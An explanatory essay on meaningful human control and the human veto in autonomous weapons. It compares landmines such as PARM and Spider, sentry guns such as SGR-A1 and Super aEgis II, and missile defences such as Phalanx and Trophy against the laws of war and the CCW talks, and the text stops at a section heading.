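# Meaningful human control over weapons: landmines, sentry guns and the missing human veto

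## The basic terms: autonomy, veto and the laws of war

"Meaningful human control" is the phrase diplomats, lawyers and campaigners most often use for the role people must keep in decisions to use force when a machine picks the target. It is part of a debate about autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human action. Much of that debate concerns future weapons, but landmines already explode without anyone deciding on each explosion, and some guns that guard borders and ships can fire without an operator's approval. What states accept in these older weapons affects what they can consistently demand of new ones.

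People who use force on purpose can differ in what they know, and in what they can still change, when the strike comes. A soldier who aims a rifle at an enemy fighter and fires has chosen that person at that moment. A soldier who buries and arms a mine under a track has chosen a place and a type of mine, and may be asleep many miles away when a vehicle drives over it days later. An operator beside a gun that shoots at any incoming missile it detects, unless the operator stops it, has not chosen the missile, but sees the gun turn towards it and has a moment, possibly a very short one, to stop the gun from firing.

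### Where a person can step in

Activation is the human act (laying, arming, launching or switching on) after which a weapon can strike by itself. Before activation, a person can decide what the weapon will react to, where it will operate and for how long. These decisions can give people a great deal of control without anyone looking at an individual target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, describes current practice in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025. The ICRC says armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons stay fixed in one place.

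The next opportunity comes at the engagement, when the machine has found something that fits its instructions and waits for a person to approve the shot.

The last comes while the engagement is under way. The machine does not wait for a person, but a person can still interrupt it. A human veto is this power to stop one particular use of force after a machine has picked the target and before it strikes.

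A veto in this sense is different from the power to call back a shot. Nobody can call back a rifle bullet, and *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, points out that this has been normal for projectiles since the sling and stone. Guided weapons with communications links have only recently allowed people to redirect or abort a projectile in flight. Some cruise missiles fly for hours, so the people who launched them may have no up-to-date view of the target at impact, but a person still chose that target. The missing veto becomes a distinct problem when no person chose the target.

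### Approval, supervised and unsupervised modes

Some guns have more than one mode, and the mode determines the operator's role. In approval mode, the weapon fires only if an operator authorises each engagement. In supervised mode, it fires by itself unless an operator stops it. In unsupervised mode, it fires by itself and nobody is in a position to stop it. Writers usually describe these modes as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop, respectively.

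| Mode | Choices before activation | Approval of each strike | Human veto | Usual phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Yes | Yes | Yes, by withholding approval | Human in the loop |
| Supervised | Yes | No | Yes, if there is time | Human on the loop |
| Unsupervised | Yes | No | No | Human out of the loop |

An operator in approval mode also holds a veto, because withholding approval stops a strike as surely as pressing a stop button. But if the operator does nothing because they are distracted, confused or dead, a gun in supervised mode will fire, while one in approval mode will not.

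Scharre and Horowitz say a weapon has a human in the loop when it engages only targets that a person has decided on. A homing missile can therefore qualify even if nobody can recall it after launch. Approval mode also meets this test, and the rifleman meets it more simply.

The term "on the loop" can suggest more control than the operator has. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had or were developing supervised defences against short-warning attacks, such as those by missiles and rockets. These defences use supervised mode because a person could not approve every shot quickly enough to defend the ship or base. That speed also makes it harder to veto a shot. Scharre and Horowitz concede that the operator may be unable to prevent a wrong engagement and may only manage to halt the system before the next one, which is useful but does not amount to a veto over the first strike.

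### Autonomy and target profiles

None of these terms requires a weapon to be intelligent. Scharre and Horowitz separate three things that people tend to conflate when they talk about "autonomy": the machine's relationship to a human controller, the complexity of the machine, and the task it performs. They compare a mine with a toaster. Both work by simple mechanical switches and need no human involvement once someone has set them going, so the difference in danger comes entirely from the task. The United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) notes that an autonomous weapon need not contain artificial intelligence, and that states have no agreed definition of the category. They disagree, among other things, about whether it includes mines.

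A machine "picks" a target only in the sense that its sensor readings match a target profile, the pattern of readings, such as weight, heat or radar signature, that makes the weapon strike. For a mine with a pressure fuse, the profile is little more than enough weight in the right place. Other profiles combine several measurements, such as the shape, infrared signature, speed and direction of travel of a type of military vehicle. Even an elaborate profile describes a class of things, and the person who activates the weapon has accepted strikes on whatever produces those readings. According to the ICRC, that person therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which individual or object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where.

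How a mine is triggered determines whether a person decides to fire it. *Amended Protocol II*, a 1996 treaty text, defines a mine as a munition designed to explode through the "presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle". A mine that works this way is victim-activated, and once armed it behaves like a gun in unsupervised mode. If a soldier watches the road and sets off the charge on seeing an enemy truck, the mine is command-detonated. The explosive may be the same, but the soldier decides when to fire, as a rifleman does.

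The same division applies to much more complicated weapons. The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a flying bomb that searches an area and dives into any radar that meets its criteria. The HARM, an American missile, also homes in on radars, and the Harpy's sensor need not be any more sophisticated than a homing missile's seeker. Scharre and Horowitz distinguish the two weapons by time and space. With a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour, the Harpy can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours. The HARM covers 90 kilometres at more than 1,200 kilometres an hour and is airborne for about four and a half minutes. That is too short to search for a target, so its crew has to fire it at a radar they already know about. A person therefore picks the HARM's target and the seeker only corrects the aim, whereas the Harpy's operator picks a kind of target and a region,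 and the weapon attacks when its sensor readings match the target profile.

That example shows the risk of judging human control by a weapon's sensor alone. Whether a human chose the target can also depend on how long the weapon stays active and over how large an area.

### Three rules from the laws of war

The laws of war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law, govern conduct in armed conflict. They impose duties on people and on the states and armed groups those people act for. The ICRC stresses that the humans who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and cannot leave this to a machine. Three of the rules, all found in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions, matter throughout what follows. The ICRC also counts them as customary law, which can bind states that never joined the protocol.

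*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or when wounds put them out of action. Suppose an army uses ordinary utility trucks to carry its troops. The other side may attack a truck while it is carrying troops, but not a truck of the same shape in which a family is fleeing. A target profile based on the truck's shape will match both.

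*Proportionality* applies even when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the attacker should expect incidental harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Attacking an army truck on an empty road poses no difficulty, but if the truck has stopped in a crowded market, the attacker has to weigh the probable deaths of shoppers against the gain from destroying one truck, and will usually have to leave it alone. The test is what the attacker could reasonably foresee at the time, whatever the eventual toll.

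*Precautions in attack* oblige the attacker to take constant care to spare civilians and to do what is feasible to avoid or reduce harm to them. This includes checking that the target is a military objective, choosing weapons and tactics with civilians in mind, and giving a warning where circumstances permit. The attacker must also do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. For example, a mortar crew about to shell a depot must hold its fire, if it can, when it sees a school bus pull up beside the depot. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations.

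All three rules depend on facts that may change between activation and strike. The fleeing family may be on the road on Tuesday and gone by Wednesday. A rifleman can check the target just before firing, and so can an operator in approval mode who has a decent picture of the target and enough time to study it, but a soldier who laid a mine last week cannot. For autonomous weapons, the ICRC's answer is that whoever activates the weapon must judge in advance every strike that could follow, across the whole area and period in which it is active.

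Of the three rules, the rule on precautions comes closest to requiring a veto, because a person can cancel an attack only if there is a way to cancel it. But the rule requires only feasible precautions, and its wording alone doesn't make clear whether it forbids a commander to choose a weapon that nobody can stop.

### The UN talks and the question they raise

The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the CCW, a 1980 treaty. UNODA explains in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* that the treaty's bans and restrictions are in separate protocols, five so far, on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017 and drafts by consensus among the treaty's member states.

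In November 2026 the treaty's review conference gave the Group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The 128 parties put off deciding whether it will be legally binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a mandate for a binding treaty to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia. The ICRC regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

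So the drafters still have to decide what that control consists of, whatever they call it, and whether it includes a veto over each strike. If it does, a victim-activated mine has never been under meaningful human control after its activation, and states that keep such mines have long accepted weapons that fail the test. They would have to give those weapons up or explain why a mine deserves an exception that a newer machine does not. If control does not require a veto, people can exercise it entirely through choices made before activation, and the drafters would have to decide how strict those choices must be.

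The meaning of "accepted" also matters. Scharre and Horowitz argue that if a rule covers weapons that have been widely used for decades without significant concerns, it almost certainly fails to identify what is new about future ones. That is a fair argument about guided missiles and ship defences, but it fits mines poorly because they have caused a great deal of concern. The ICRC describes the humanitarian consequences of their use as unacceptable, and in 1997 a large majority of states agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, the kind that a person sets off. The ban does not cover anti-vehicle mines, which many states still regard as lawful even though they too can explode without anyone having a chance to stop them.

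## How landmines strike without a human decision

Depending on its design, a mine may detonate in response to weight, a pull on a wire, a change in the magnetic field, a vibration or a sound. The narrower the range of signals that triggers a mine (its target profile), the fewer bystanders can set it off.

| Mine | Target profile | Who or what can fit it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine | Enough weight in the right place | A soldier, a farmer or a child; for heavier versions, a tank or a loaded bus |
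| Tripwire mine | Movement of the wire | A patrol, a villager or a deer |
| Anti-vehicle mine with a magnetic or seismic sensor | A large mass of moving steel, or the ground vibration of a heavy vehicle | A tank, a tractor, a lorry carrying troops or one carrying food aid |
| Naval mine with an acoustic sensor | Underwater sounds that match a stored signature | An enemy warship, a friendly ship of the same class or a merchant ship with similar machinery |

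A mine with a magnetic or seismic sensor can explode without being touched. Its makers can tune it to ignore people and small cars, but the sensor detects a lorry's steel or vibration, not what the lorry is carrying.

Naval mines can have much more specific profiles, because engines and propellers give many ships a distinctive sound. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* (2017) splits targeting into three tasks: defining a class of target, selecting a target and engaging it. For naval and anti-tank mines, people define the class by choosing the signatures, and the mine selects and engages the target without an operator. The article therefore calls such mines "two-thirds autonomous".

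Writers disagree about whether the simplest mines count as autonomous weapons. The ICRC includes them, calling mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. In the War on the Rocks article *An Ethical Mine Field?*, Sauer (2024) excludes the tripwire mine because it is only ever on or off and selects nothing, but includes anti-tank mines with sensors, though he calls their autonomy crude. This distinction is hard to defend, since a sensor that fires at anything heavy enough also has only two outcomes. At a 2016 expert meeting, which the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) summarises, all three speakers on the subject agreed that there was no clear boundary between "automated" and "autonomous" weapons. The label makes no difference to the human veto, because nobody can stop either kind of mine once its target has set it off.

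### One mine, from the order to the explosion

The German PARM is a Cold War anti-tank mine that recently went back into production. It stands on a tripod beside a road and fires a warhead into the side of a passing tank. According to Shephard Media's *Germany orders PARM remote anti-tank weapon*, a soldier can fire it remotely, or a vehicle can set it off by crossing a cable or passing a sensor.

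Suppose a commander wants to keep enemy tanks off a forest road and orders engineers to block it with a PARM. The engineers choose a bend, place the mine under cover, run its cable across the road and arm it. Their choice of mine also sets the target profile. According to Sauer, a car can cross the cable safely, while a tank presses on it hard enough to fire the warhead. The engineers then leave. The mine stays live for 40 days before it switches itself to a safe mode, as Militarnyi's *Very good feedback from Ukraine* reports, and nobody can switch it off remotely during that time.

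On the twenty-third day something heavy drives over the cable and the mine fires. It may be the enemy tank the commander had in mind, one of the army's own tanks that has taken a wrong turn, or an enemy crew on its way to surrender. Sauer adds the case of a heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in its tyre, which could put unusual pressure on one point of the cable.

The commander and the engineers decided quite a lot beforehand:

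- where to put the mine
- what type to use, and therefore what would set it off
- how many mines to lay, and how close together
- whether to mark or fence the area
- how long the mine would stay live, within what its timer allowed

Nobody decided which vehicle the mine would hit, when, or under what circumstances, such as whether the truck held soldiers or refugees, or whether a ceasefire had begun three days earlier.

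The choices made in advance can still prevent a great deal of harm. A PARM on a closed road in an evacuated district is much less likely to injure or kill civilians than the same mine on a road that farmers use every morning. But these choices depend on the engineers' forecast of who will use the road. Whichever moment the law treats as the attack, that forecast has to stay right for 40 days, or indefinitely if the mine has no timer.

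When a machine scatters mines, a single forecast of what will set them off has to cover many more possible explosions. The US Army's Volcano dispenser can spread up to 960 mines over 32 acres. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, July 2026) reported that the Army was testing an autonomous version. If no soldier rides along, there may be nobody there to notice a footpath or an occupied house before the mines are laid.

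### Command detonation and the Spider dispute

The Claymore, a very common mine that throws fragments in one direction, can be set off by an operator's command or by a victim hitting a tripwire. Human Rights Watch's *Development and Production of New Landmines* (2005) notes that the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty permits using it with command detonation but prohibits using it with a tripwire.

An operator who cannot see the target clearly is not much of a safeguard, however. Human Rights Watch asked how a soldier using Matrix, an American system for detonating Claymores by radio from a laptop, would identify a person from far away. The Army's programme manager replied that the system used electro-optical and infrared sensors and visual identification, with no tripwires. The Army didn't disclose the operating distance, so the concern remained.

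Spider is a more ambitious attempt to put a person in charge of a minefield. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Spider XM-7 Network Command Munition* (2008) describes a field of up to 63 control units with up to six grenades each, or 378 grenades in total. Soldiers place the units by hand and spread tripwires around them. When something touches a wire, the unit sends a radio signal to an operator, who can fire one grenade, several or none. Spider therefore works in approval mode, and the tripwire is only an alarm. Animals trip the wires too, as StrategyPage's *A Kinder And Gentler Land Mine* (2009) points out, so troops have to watch the area and check what is there.

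The original design also had a "battle override" mode, which bypassed the operator and fired the grenades as soon as anything touched a wire. Human Rights Watch objected that this turned Spider into the kind of anti-personnel mine the treaty bans, although the United States had never joined the treaty. The Pentagon told Congress in a 2001 report, which Human Rights Watch quotes, that the military chiefs considered Spider without the feature "insufficient to meet tactical operational conditions and electronic countermeasures". Without the override, an enemy could disarm the whole field by jamming the radio link.

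The Pentagon also stressed that the operator could take back control at any time. An operator who saw civilians approaching could have switched the override off before they reached the wires. But once someone touched a wire, the grenade fired, and the operator had no chance to veto the strike.

In December 2005, Congress barred a production decision until the Army had reviewed the possible indiscriminate effects of new mine technologies. Human Rights Watch (2006) says the override led Congress to ask for the review. In August 2006, Senators Patrick Leahy and Arlen Specter introduced a bill to stop the government from buying victim-activated weapons. By then, the Army had signed a $31 million contract for a limited first production run.

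In July 2008 the Army announced that it would field Spider without the override. Pentagon documents give different reasons. The Inspector General says the Army had decided it did not need the mode to protect its forces. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, in its 2008 review *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition*, attributes the removal to "congressional interest" and budget actions. DOT&E's explanation fits better, because the Army and the Pentagon acted as if the mode had been needed. The Army paid for a two-year programme to make up for its loss, and a Pentagon council revised Spider's requirement on combat casualties to match what the operator-only version could achieve.

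Losing the autonomous mode made Spider less effective militarily, though the tests don't isolate this effect well. DOT&E's 2009 review, also titled *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition*, found that the loss and the system's complexity together reduced a unit's ability to control and fight a munition field. After the Army changed its tactics and training, soldiers achieved lethal effects in 15 of 16 missions in a May 2010 test. DOT&E judged Spider effective if operators and observers communicated efficiently and had clear rules of engagement.

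An upgraded version did much worse in October 2018. It contributed to the response to only 60 per cent of intrusions, and its control station completed 59 per cent of missions without an essential failure, against a requirement of 91 per cent. DOT&E reported immature software, poor reliability and a system that soldiers found difficult to use, so the result is weak evidence for or against human approval. But tests also exposed vulnerabilities to electronic warfare, which supports at least part of the military chiefs' warning, because a veto exercised by radio can be lost when the link fails.

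Spider shows that designers can add a veto to a mine, but they could also easily remove it. The Pentagon had described the override as a software feature, so a setting determined whether the treaty allowed or banned the munition. C4ISRNET's *New Spider munition upgrades keep humans in the loop* (2018) accepts the Army's claim that Spider is not a landmine, but only while the human stays in the loop and soldiers collect the units afterwards. Political support for that restriction can also change. In December 2025 a Pentagon memo lifted the general US ban on using anti-personnel mines, according to *Understanding Landmines* (2020), an explainer that the campaign group FCNL has since updated.

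### Newer mines and their off switches

By 2005, the Pentagon was already working on mines that classify their targets. Human Rights Watch described one such project that year, the "Intelligent Munitions System", which had both an autonomous and an operator-controlled mode. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has made such projects more urgent. Russian minefields did much to stop Ukraine's 2023 counter-offensive, and Sauer writes that European NATO states took notice.

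The US Army first fielded the XM204 in Europe on 4 December 2025, with a cavalry regiment based in Germany. *XM204 terrain-shaping munition achieves Urgent Materiel Release* (Chambers, 2026) describes a launcher whose submunitions use sensors to detect vehicles and then attack them from above. The munition destroys itself on a timer, and soldiers can recover it only if they have not armed it. The XM204 detects vehicles in a more elaborate way than a pressure mine does, but it still strikes without an operator's approval.

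Lithuania and the Czech Republic have bought the Sentry, a Finnish anti-tank mine that units can control remotely. The Czech framework agreement runs for seven years and is worth up to $172 million, according to Militarnyi's *Czech Republic procures smart anti-tank mines*. The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence says the Sentry "recognizes and identifies hostile targets". "Hostile" is probably an overstatement. Sensors may distinguish a tank from a lorry, or even one model of tank from another, but Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, so the model alone is not enough to tell whose tank it is.

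PARM's maker, TDW, is developing a successor, PARM NextGen, with first deliveries expected by the end of 2026. Militarnyi reports that vibration, acoustic and infrared sensors will replace the cable, and Spartanat (2024) adds that the mine can use AI to evaluate images. Soldiers will also have a radio remote control that works from several hundred metres away, with "safe", "arm" and "fire" as its main buttons, according to EDR Magazine's *TDW details its PARM NextGen antitank mine*.

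Each button on the remote control gives the soldier a different role. Pressing "fire" overrides the automatic sensor, so the mine becomes command-detonated. Pressing "arm" leaves the strike to the sensor, and pressing "safe" prevents it. If a soldier watching the road sees a school bus coming and presses "safe" in time, that is a human veto. If the soldier is asleep or out of range, the mine is in unsupervised mode, however good the remote control is.

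Switches for a whole minefield have the same limit, since turning the field off prevents a particular explosion only if somebody knows who is about to trigger it. The US landmine policy of 2020 allowed the military to acquire "on/off" systems that troops could turn on when a threat appeared and off when it passed, according to Landmine Monitor's *United States*. The Polish company MBF Group is assembling a consortium to build "smart minefields" with seismic and acoustic detection and remote control. QOSHE's *NATO Is Building ‘Smart Minefields’ Along the Russian Border* (2026) says a prototype has already worked in real-world conditions. An off switch can still save lives by shortening the time a field is live and by letting friendly troops through.

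OECD's *Ukraine Develops AI-Powered Autonomous Landmines Capable of Target Discrimination* (2026) reports that Ukraine's digital ministry is developing mines that would classify people as civilians, children or combatants before detonating. The entry is an AI-generated summary in an AI incident monitor, so it is weak evidence that such mines exist or work.

### Whether more autonomy makes a mine more discriminating

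Sauer argues that anti-vehicle mines are an exception to the assumption, made in most criticism of autonomous weapons, that giving a machine more to do makes it more dangerous. These mines already select and engage targets on their own, and existing law permits many of them, so the practical choice is between a crude sensor and a better one.

A hypothetical PARM mine would fire only when several sensors agreed on the target. The vehicle would have to weigh as much as a main battle tank and match a T-72 in appearance, heat, exhaust and sound. A truck with a pebble in its tyre would pass unharmed. Soldiers could also switch the mine off over an encrypted network.

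Sauer judges both mines by whether an operator can foresee what the weapon will do after activation, can retake control at any point, and is answerable for the outcome. He argues that the imagined mine does better on the first two requirements, which makes it easier to hold somebody responsible. He concludes that it allows more meaningful human control than the old PARM and that armies should prefer it on legal grounds.

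"More autonomy" is a slightly misleading name for this improvement. As Sauer says, the mine still selects and engages targets. The improvement narrows the target profile and lets people switch the mine off. His argument supports those two features, but would not support a change that let a mine attack a wider range of targets.

One of several difficulties he raises himself is how often such a mine may be wrong. He asks whether one false positive in a million would be safe enough, or whether it should be one in ten million. Much depends on the traffic. A mine that stays live for 40 days beside a road used by 1,000 civilian vehicles a day would have to let 40,000 of them pass. At one error in a million per vehicle, it would have about a 4 per cent chance of hitting one. An army with one such mine on each of fifty similar roads should expect about two wrongful strikes. At one error in ten million,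 the chance of even one strike across all fifty roads falls to about 18 per cent. These figures optimistically assume that errors are independent. If the software mistakes one model of crane for a tank, it may do so every time that model drives past.

An enemy could also fool the sensors. Sauer wonders whether designers should keep the pressure cable as a fallback, so that nobody can trick a mine that relies on computer vision into firing at a minivan. According to Militarnyi, the real PARM NextGen drops the cable.

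Soldiers may lose the radio link they use to turn off a mine, as they may with Spider. If the mine shuts down whenever it loses contact, an enemy can use a jammer to disable it and open the road. If it stays live, the soldiers can't turn it off in the middle of a battle, when they may most need to.

"No matter the technology, landmines are indiscriminate weapons," the US campaign against landmines said in a statement quoted by Common Dreams (2021). The campaign was responding to American policy on anti-personnel mines with limited lifespans. Its objection to those mines is strong, because a timer shortens the danger but does not help the mine distinguish a soldier from a child. The objection is less convincing against a mine that only tanks can set off. A tank is a military object wherever it stands, whereas a person's status can depend on conduct, such as surrendering, that a profile of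 shape, heat and weight would miss. Sauer calls anti-tank mines a "niche case", and his reasoning gives little support to a mine that sorts people into civilians and combatants.

In comparing the new mine with the old PARM, Sauer also assumes that the old PARM is acceptable. A new mine can be safer than a lawful predecessor and still fall short of a reasonable standard of control. Sauer's own standard requires the operator to be able to retake control at any point during the weapon's operation. The old PARM fails that requirement for its entire 40 days, even though armies may lawfully use it.

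## How sentry guns and ship defence guns involve their operators

Soldiers usually leave a mine after laying it, but a sentry gun normally has an operator watching its camera feed. The gun is a turret that can find, follow and, in some designs, shoot people by itself. Whether the operator has a human veto depends on the gun's mode.

SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by a Stockholm research institute, found only three models of sentry gun, the SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II from South Korea and the Sentry Tech from Israel. Guns that shoot down missiles are much more common, and for decades armed forces have had versions that fire without human approval. People have objected far less to these, mainly because they shoot at missiles rather than people.

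### From detection to firing

Suppose a man walks towards a border fence at night and a sentry gun covers the ground in front of it.

1. *Detect.* Daylight and infrared cameras scan the area and pick up something warm that moves. Super aEgis II can reportedly detect a human-sized target 2.2 kilometres away at night and 3 kilometres away by day.
2. *Classify.* Software compares the heat and movement with the target profile. A match means that a person is probably there, and the gun alerts an operator. It does not show whether the man is a soldier, a smuggler or a farmer looking for a goat.
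3. *Track.* The turret turns to keep the gun on him.
4. *Warn.* The operator or a recorded voice challenges him through a loudspeaker. He may answer, turn back or raise his hands.
5. *Fire.* The gun shoots, on the operator's command in approval mode and by itself in the other two modes.

In approval mode, the software does the first three steps and the operator usually takes over at the warning. In supervised mode, the operator can intervene at any time between the alert and the first shot. The warning gives both the operator and the man at the fence time to respond, but a gun that shoots at missiles has no warning step.

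### The SGR-A1

Samsung Techwin built the SGR-A1 sentry gun for South Korea's border with the North, which runs through the four-kilometre-wide Demilitarised Zone (DMZ). In *The South Korean Sentry*, an essay defending the gun, Velez-Green (2015) says it can spot people up to two miles away by day and hit them with a light machine gun from up to 800 metres.

Its target profile is a human being. According to Velez-Green, Samsung's engineers programmed the gun to treat anyone in the DMZ as an enemy, because the zone is so heavily fortified that no civilians are there. Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot* adds that the gun challenges intruders by voice and requires an access code. A North Korean soldier who walked south to defect would fit the profile and would not know the code. Whether he survived would depend on the gun's reported ability to recognise raised hands, or on an operator.

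Accounts of whether the gun needs an operator's approval contradict each other. Velez-Green collected most of the statements below.

| Who | What they said | Mode it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Myung Ho Yoo, leader of Samsung's design team, 2007 | The decision to shoot "should be made by a human, not the robot" | Disputed |
| Samsung, quoted in *Popular Science*, 2007 | A person must engage a key before pressing the "fire" button | Approval |
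| Huh Kwang-hak, Samsung spokesperson, 2010 | The robots "cannot automatically fire" | Approval |
| A California Polytechnic report for the US Office of Naval Research | The gun has an autonomous function | Supervised |
| Ronald Arkin, a roboticist, and several news outlets | The same | Supervised |
| A participant at the ICRC's 2016 expert meeting | Korean sentry guns have a human "in the loop" | Approval |
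| SIPRI, 2017 | The gun can reportedly only alert an operator, who then takes control | Approval |

Velez-Green reads Yoo's remark as implying that the robot could make the decision, even if it should not. That inference is weak, since an engineer whose gun always needed a person to make the decision could have said the same thing. The news reports are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent reports would be, because journalists may have repeated one another.

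Samsung's denials also do not settle whether its sentry gun has an automatic mode. Velez-Green points out that South Korea had already received bad press about killer robots on its border, so neither the company nor the government could have admitted to such a mode. He concludes that outsiders cannot be sure. Scharre and Horowitz list sources on both sides without choosing between them.

How soldiers used the gun is better documented than what it could do. SIPRI says each robot reportedly needed at least two people, an operator and a commander. *S. Korea Deploys Sentry Robot Along N. Korea Border* (2014), a news report reposted on a blog, describes a similar arrangement in the military's trial of a border robot, apparently the SGR-A1. The robot alerts a command centre, and if the operator there cannot identify the intruder by sound or video, they can order the robot to fire its gun or grenade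 launcher.

This is approval mode, but the operator may approve a shot because identification has failed. The veto protects strangers much less if the operator assumes they are enemies.

Sources disagree even about the gun's location. Velez-Green places it in the DMZ, with several units reportedly in operation, and the news report mentions a guard post in the zone's central section. SIPRI says South Korea never fielded any of these guns there, because the 1953 armistice prohibits weapons in the zone. That doesn't settle the question, since armies do not always observe such prohibitions. The sources may also be loosely describing the same deployment, since a gun just south of the zone can cover it. SIPRI adds that the South Korean army used the SGR-A1 experimentally in Afghanistan and Iraq, and that the gun had been retired by 2017.

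### Super aEgis II and its customers

DODAAM, the South Korean maker of Super aEgis II, has been much more open about automatic fire. Army Guide's product listing, *Super aEgis II Robot*, includes "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety" among the turret's features. The turret can carry a heavy machine gun, a 40-millimetre grenade launcher or portable anti-aircraft missiles.

SIPRI, citing a 2015 BBC article, says DODAAM originally intended the gun to carry out every step by itself, including questioning and warning people through a speech interface. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then revised the gun to offer all three modes. In approval mode, the operator must enter a password to unlock firing and then give a manual command to shoot. According to DODAAM, every customer had set the gun to this mode. SIPRI names Qatar and the United Arab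 Emirates as reported buyers, which use it to protect air bases and other important sites.

Encouragingly, military customers wanted human approval even though no treaty required it. But the assurance comes from the company that sells the gun, and it describes how customers had configured their guns at the time. The revised design includes the other two modes, so a customer that chose approval mode could presumably switch to one of them.

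A participant at the ICRC's meeting said that Korean sentry guns kept a human in the loop. That may have been true of how the guns were used, but it conflicts with the maker's account of what the Super aEgis II can do. It also conflicts with the ICRC's background paper for the same meeting, which says the gun can attack either by remote operation or autonomously.

StrategyPage (2020) reports that one of these guns, in a concrete tower on the DMZ, failed to fire when ordered to during a brief exchange of shots in May 2020. It says the gun can fire automatically at people trying to cross, but that operators in a control centre "more often" fire it remotely. If so, soldiers sometimes used an automatic mode, which would contradict DODAAM's earlier assurance unless South Korea became a customer later. A single news item is not enough to establish that. The order to fire suggests that people were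 in charge of the gun that day.

Super aEgis II can reportedly detect explosives under a person's outer clothing, and DODAAM was working on software to tell friend from foe by uniform. These features would narrow the target profile but would not identify an enemy soldier who wanted to surrender, since he would still be wearing the enemy's uniform.

### The guns on the Gaza barrier

Israeli forces used the Sentry Tech to guard the border with Gaza. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting described it as an automated gun system that is mounted on a pillbox and can carry light or anti-tank weapons. Its sensors detect people and alert operators, who fire by remote control from a distant station.

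A participant asked whether the gun could also fire autonomously. The speaker replied that it "was only used to fire by remote control", which describes how the gun was used but not what it could do. The ICRC's background paper mentions reports that sentry guns could also select and attack targets by themselves, including a 2007 *Wired* article about Israel's border guns. SIPRI, however, found no sign of such a mode. The sources agree that the gun was fired remotely in practice and disagree only about whether it could also fire autonomously.

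The guns target people near the barrier. SIPRI says all three sentry guns recognise people mainly by heat and movement and cannot tell civilians from soldiers, so on the Gaza border only the operator could make that distinction.

### Phalanx and the mode that fires unless stopped

Phalanx is an American 20-millimetre gun that serves as a ship's last line of defence against missiles at close range. Its manufacturer reported 25 user states in 2016, according to the ICRC. The land version, called C-RAM, defends military bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds.

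The gun's target profile describes how something moves. SIPRI lists three tests:

- whether the object is getting closer
- whether its predicted path would hit the ship
- whether its speed falls between a lower and an upper limit, which the crew can adjust

A missile flying at the ship passes all of them. An airliner flying away fails the first test, and a slow helicopter may fail the last. But a friendly jet that flew fast and straight at the ship could pass all three, and SIPRI notes that guns of this kind rarely have electronic equipment to identify friendly aircraft. To reduce this risk, operators of air defence systems usually load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into the system, which uses them to work out where it can safely fire.

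Air defence systems generally have both an approval mode and a supervised mode. SIPRI assumes that last-resort guns such as Phalanx normally run in supervised mode, but says there is too little information about rules of engagement to compare systems in detail. Crews of longer-range systems such as Patriot and Iron Dome choose the mode according to the threat. Aegis, the combat system that coordinates a warship's weapons, uses its fully automatic mode only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles.

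The main reason for supervised mode is speed. Speed matters most when several missiles arrive together, because an operator in approval mode would have to authorise each shot in turn.

A speaker at the ICRC meeting said that a commander also decides when to activate C-RAM, watches it while it runs, and can switch it off. The speaker said the system operates for limited periods, its bullets self-destruct if they miss, and nobody had reported any harm to bystanders in 11 years. That is a good record, but it covers only reported harm and comes from a presentation on the system's military usefulness.

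### Guns and launchers that protect vehicles

Active protection systems defend tanks in the way Phalanx defends ships. Israel's Trophy uses radar to detect rockets and missiles, and fires small metal balls at any that its computer calculates will hit the vehicle. Crews normally keep Trophy switched on for a whole journey.

SIPRI identified 17 models, seven of them in use, and found that all were designed to go from detection to interception without a person's approval. Scharre and Horowitz class such systems as supervised because the crew can override them or shut them down if something goes wrong. But SIPRI says the time available is far too short for a person to authorise or supervise an interception. The crew can therefore hardly ever veto a particular shot, so these weapons are closer to unsupervised mode than their label suggests.

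A projectile about to hit a tank is an uncontroversial target, but people may be standing beside the tank. Many systems fire explosive rounds, and SIPRI says the US military worried that these could endanger civilians and friendly troops. Trophy's use in Gaza in 2014 reportedly caused no civilian casualties.

The crew may also control the weapon remotely. SIPRI says published details suggest that Trophy shuts down if it is on an unmanned vehicle and loses contact with its operator. On the same question, a speaker at the ICRC meeting said that operators should not use the system over unreliable links, and that an operator who let it continue without contact would be accountable for that decision. This is less reassuring because a rule for operators does not itself stop the weapon when contact is lost.

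### Why these targets cause less argument

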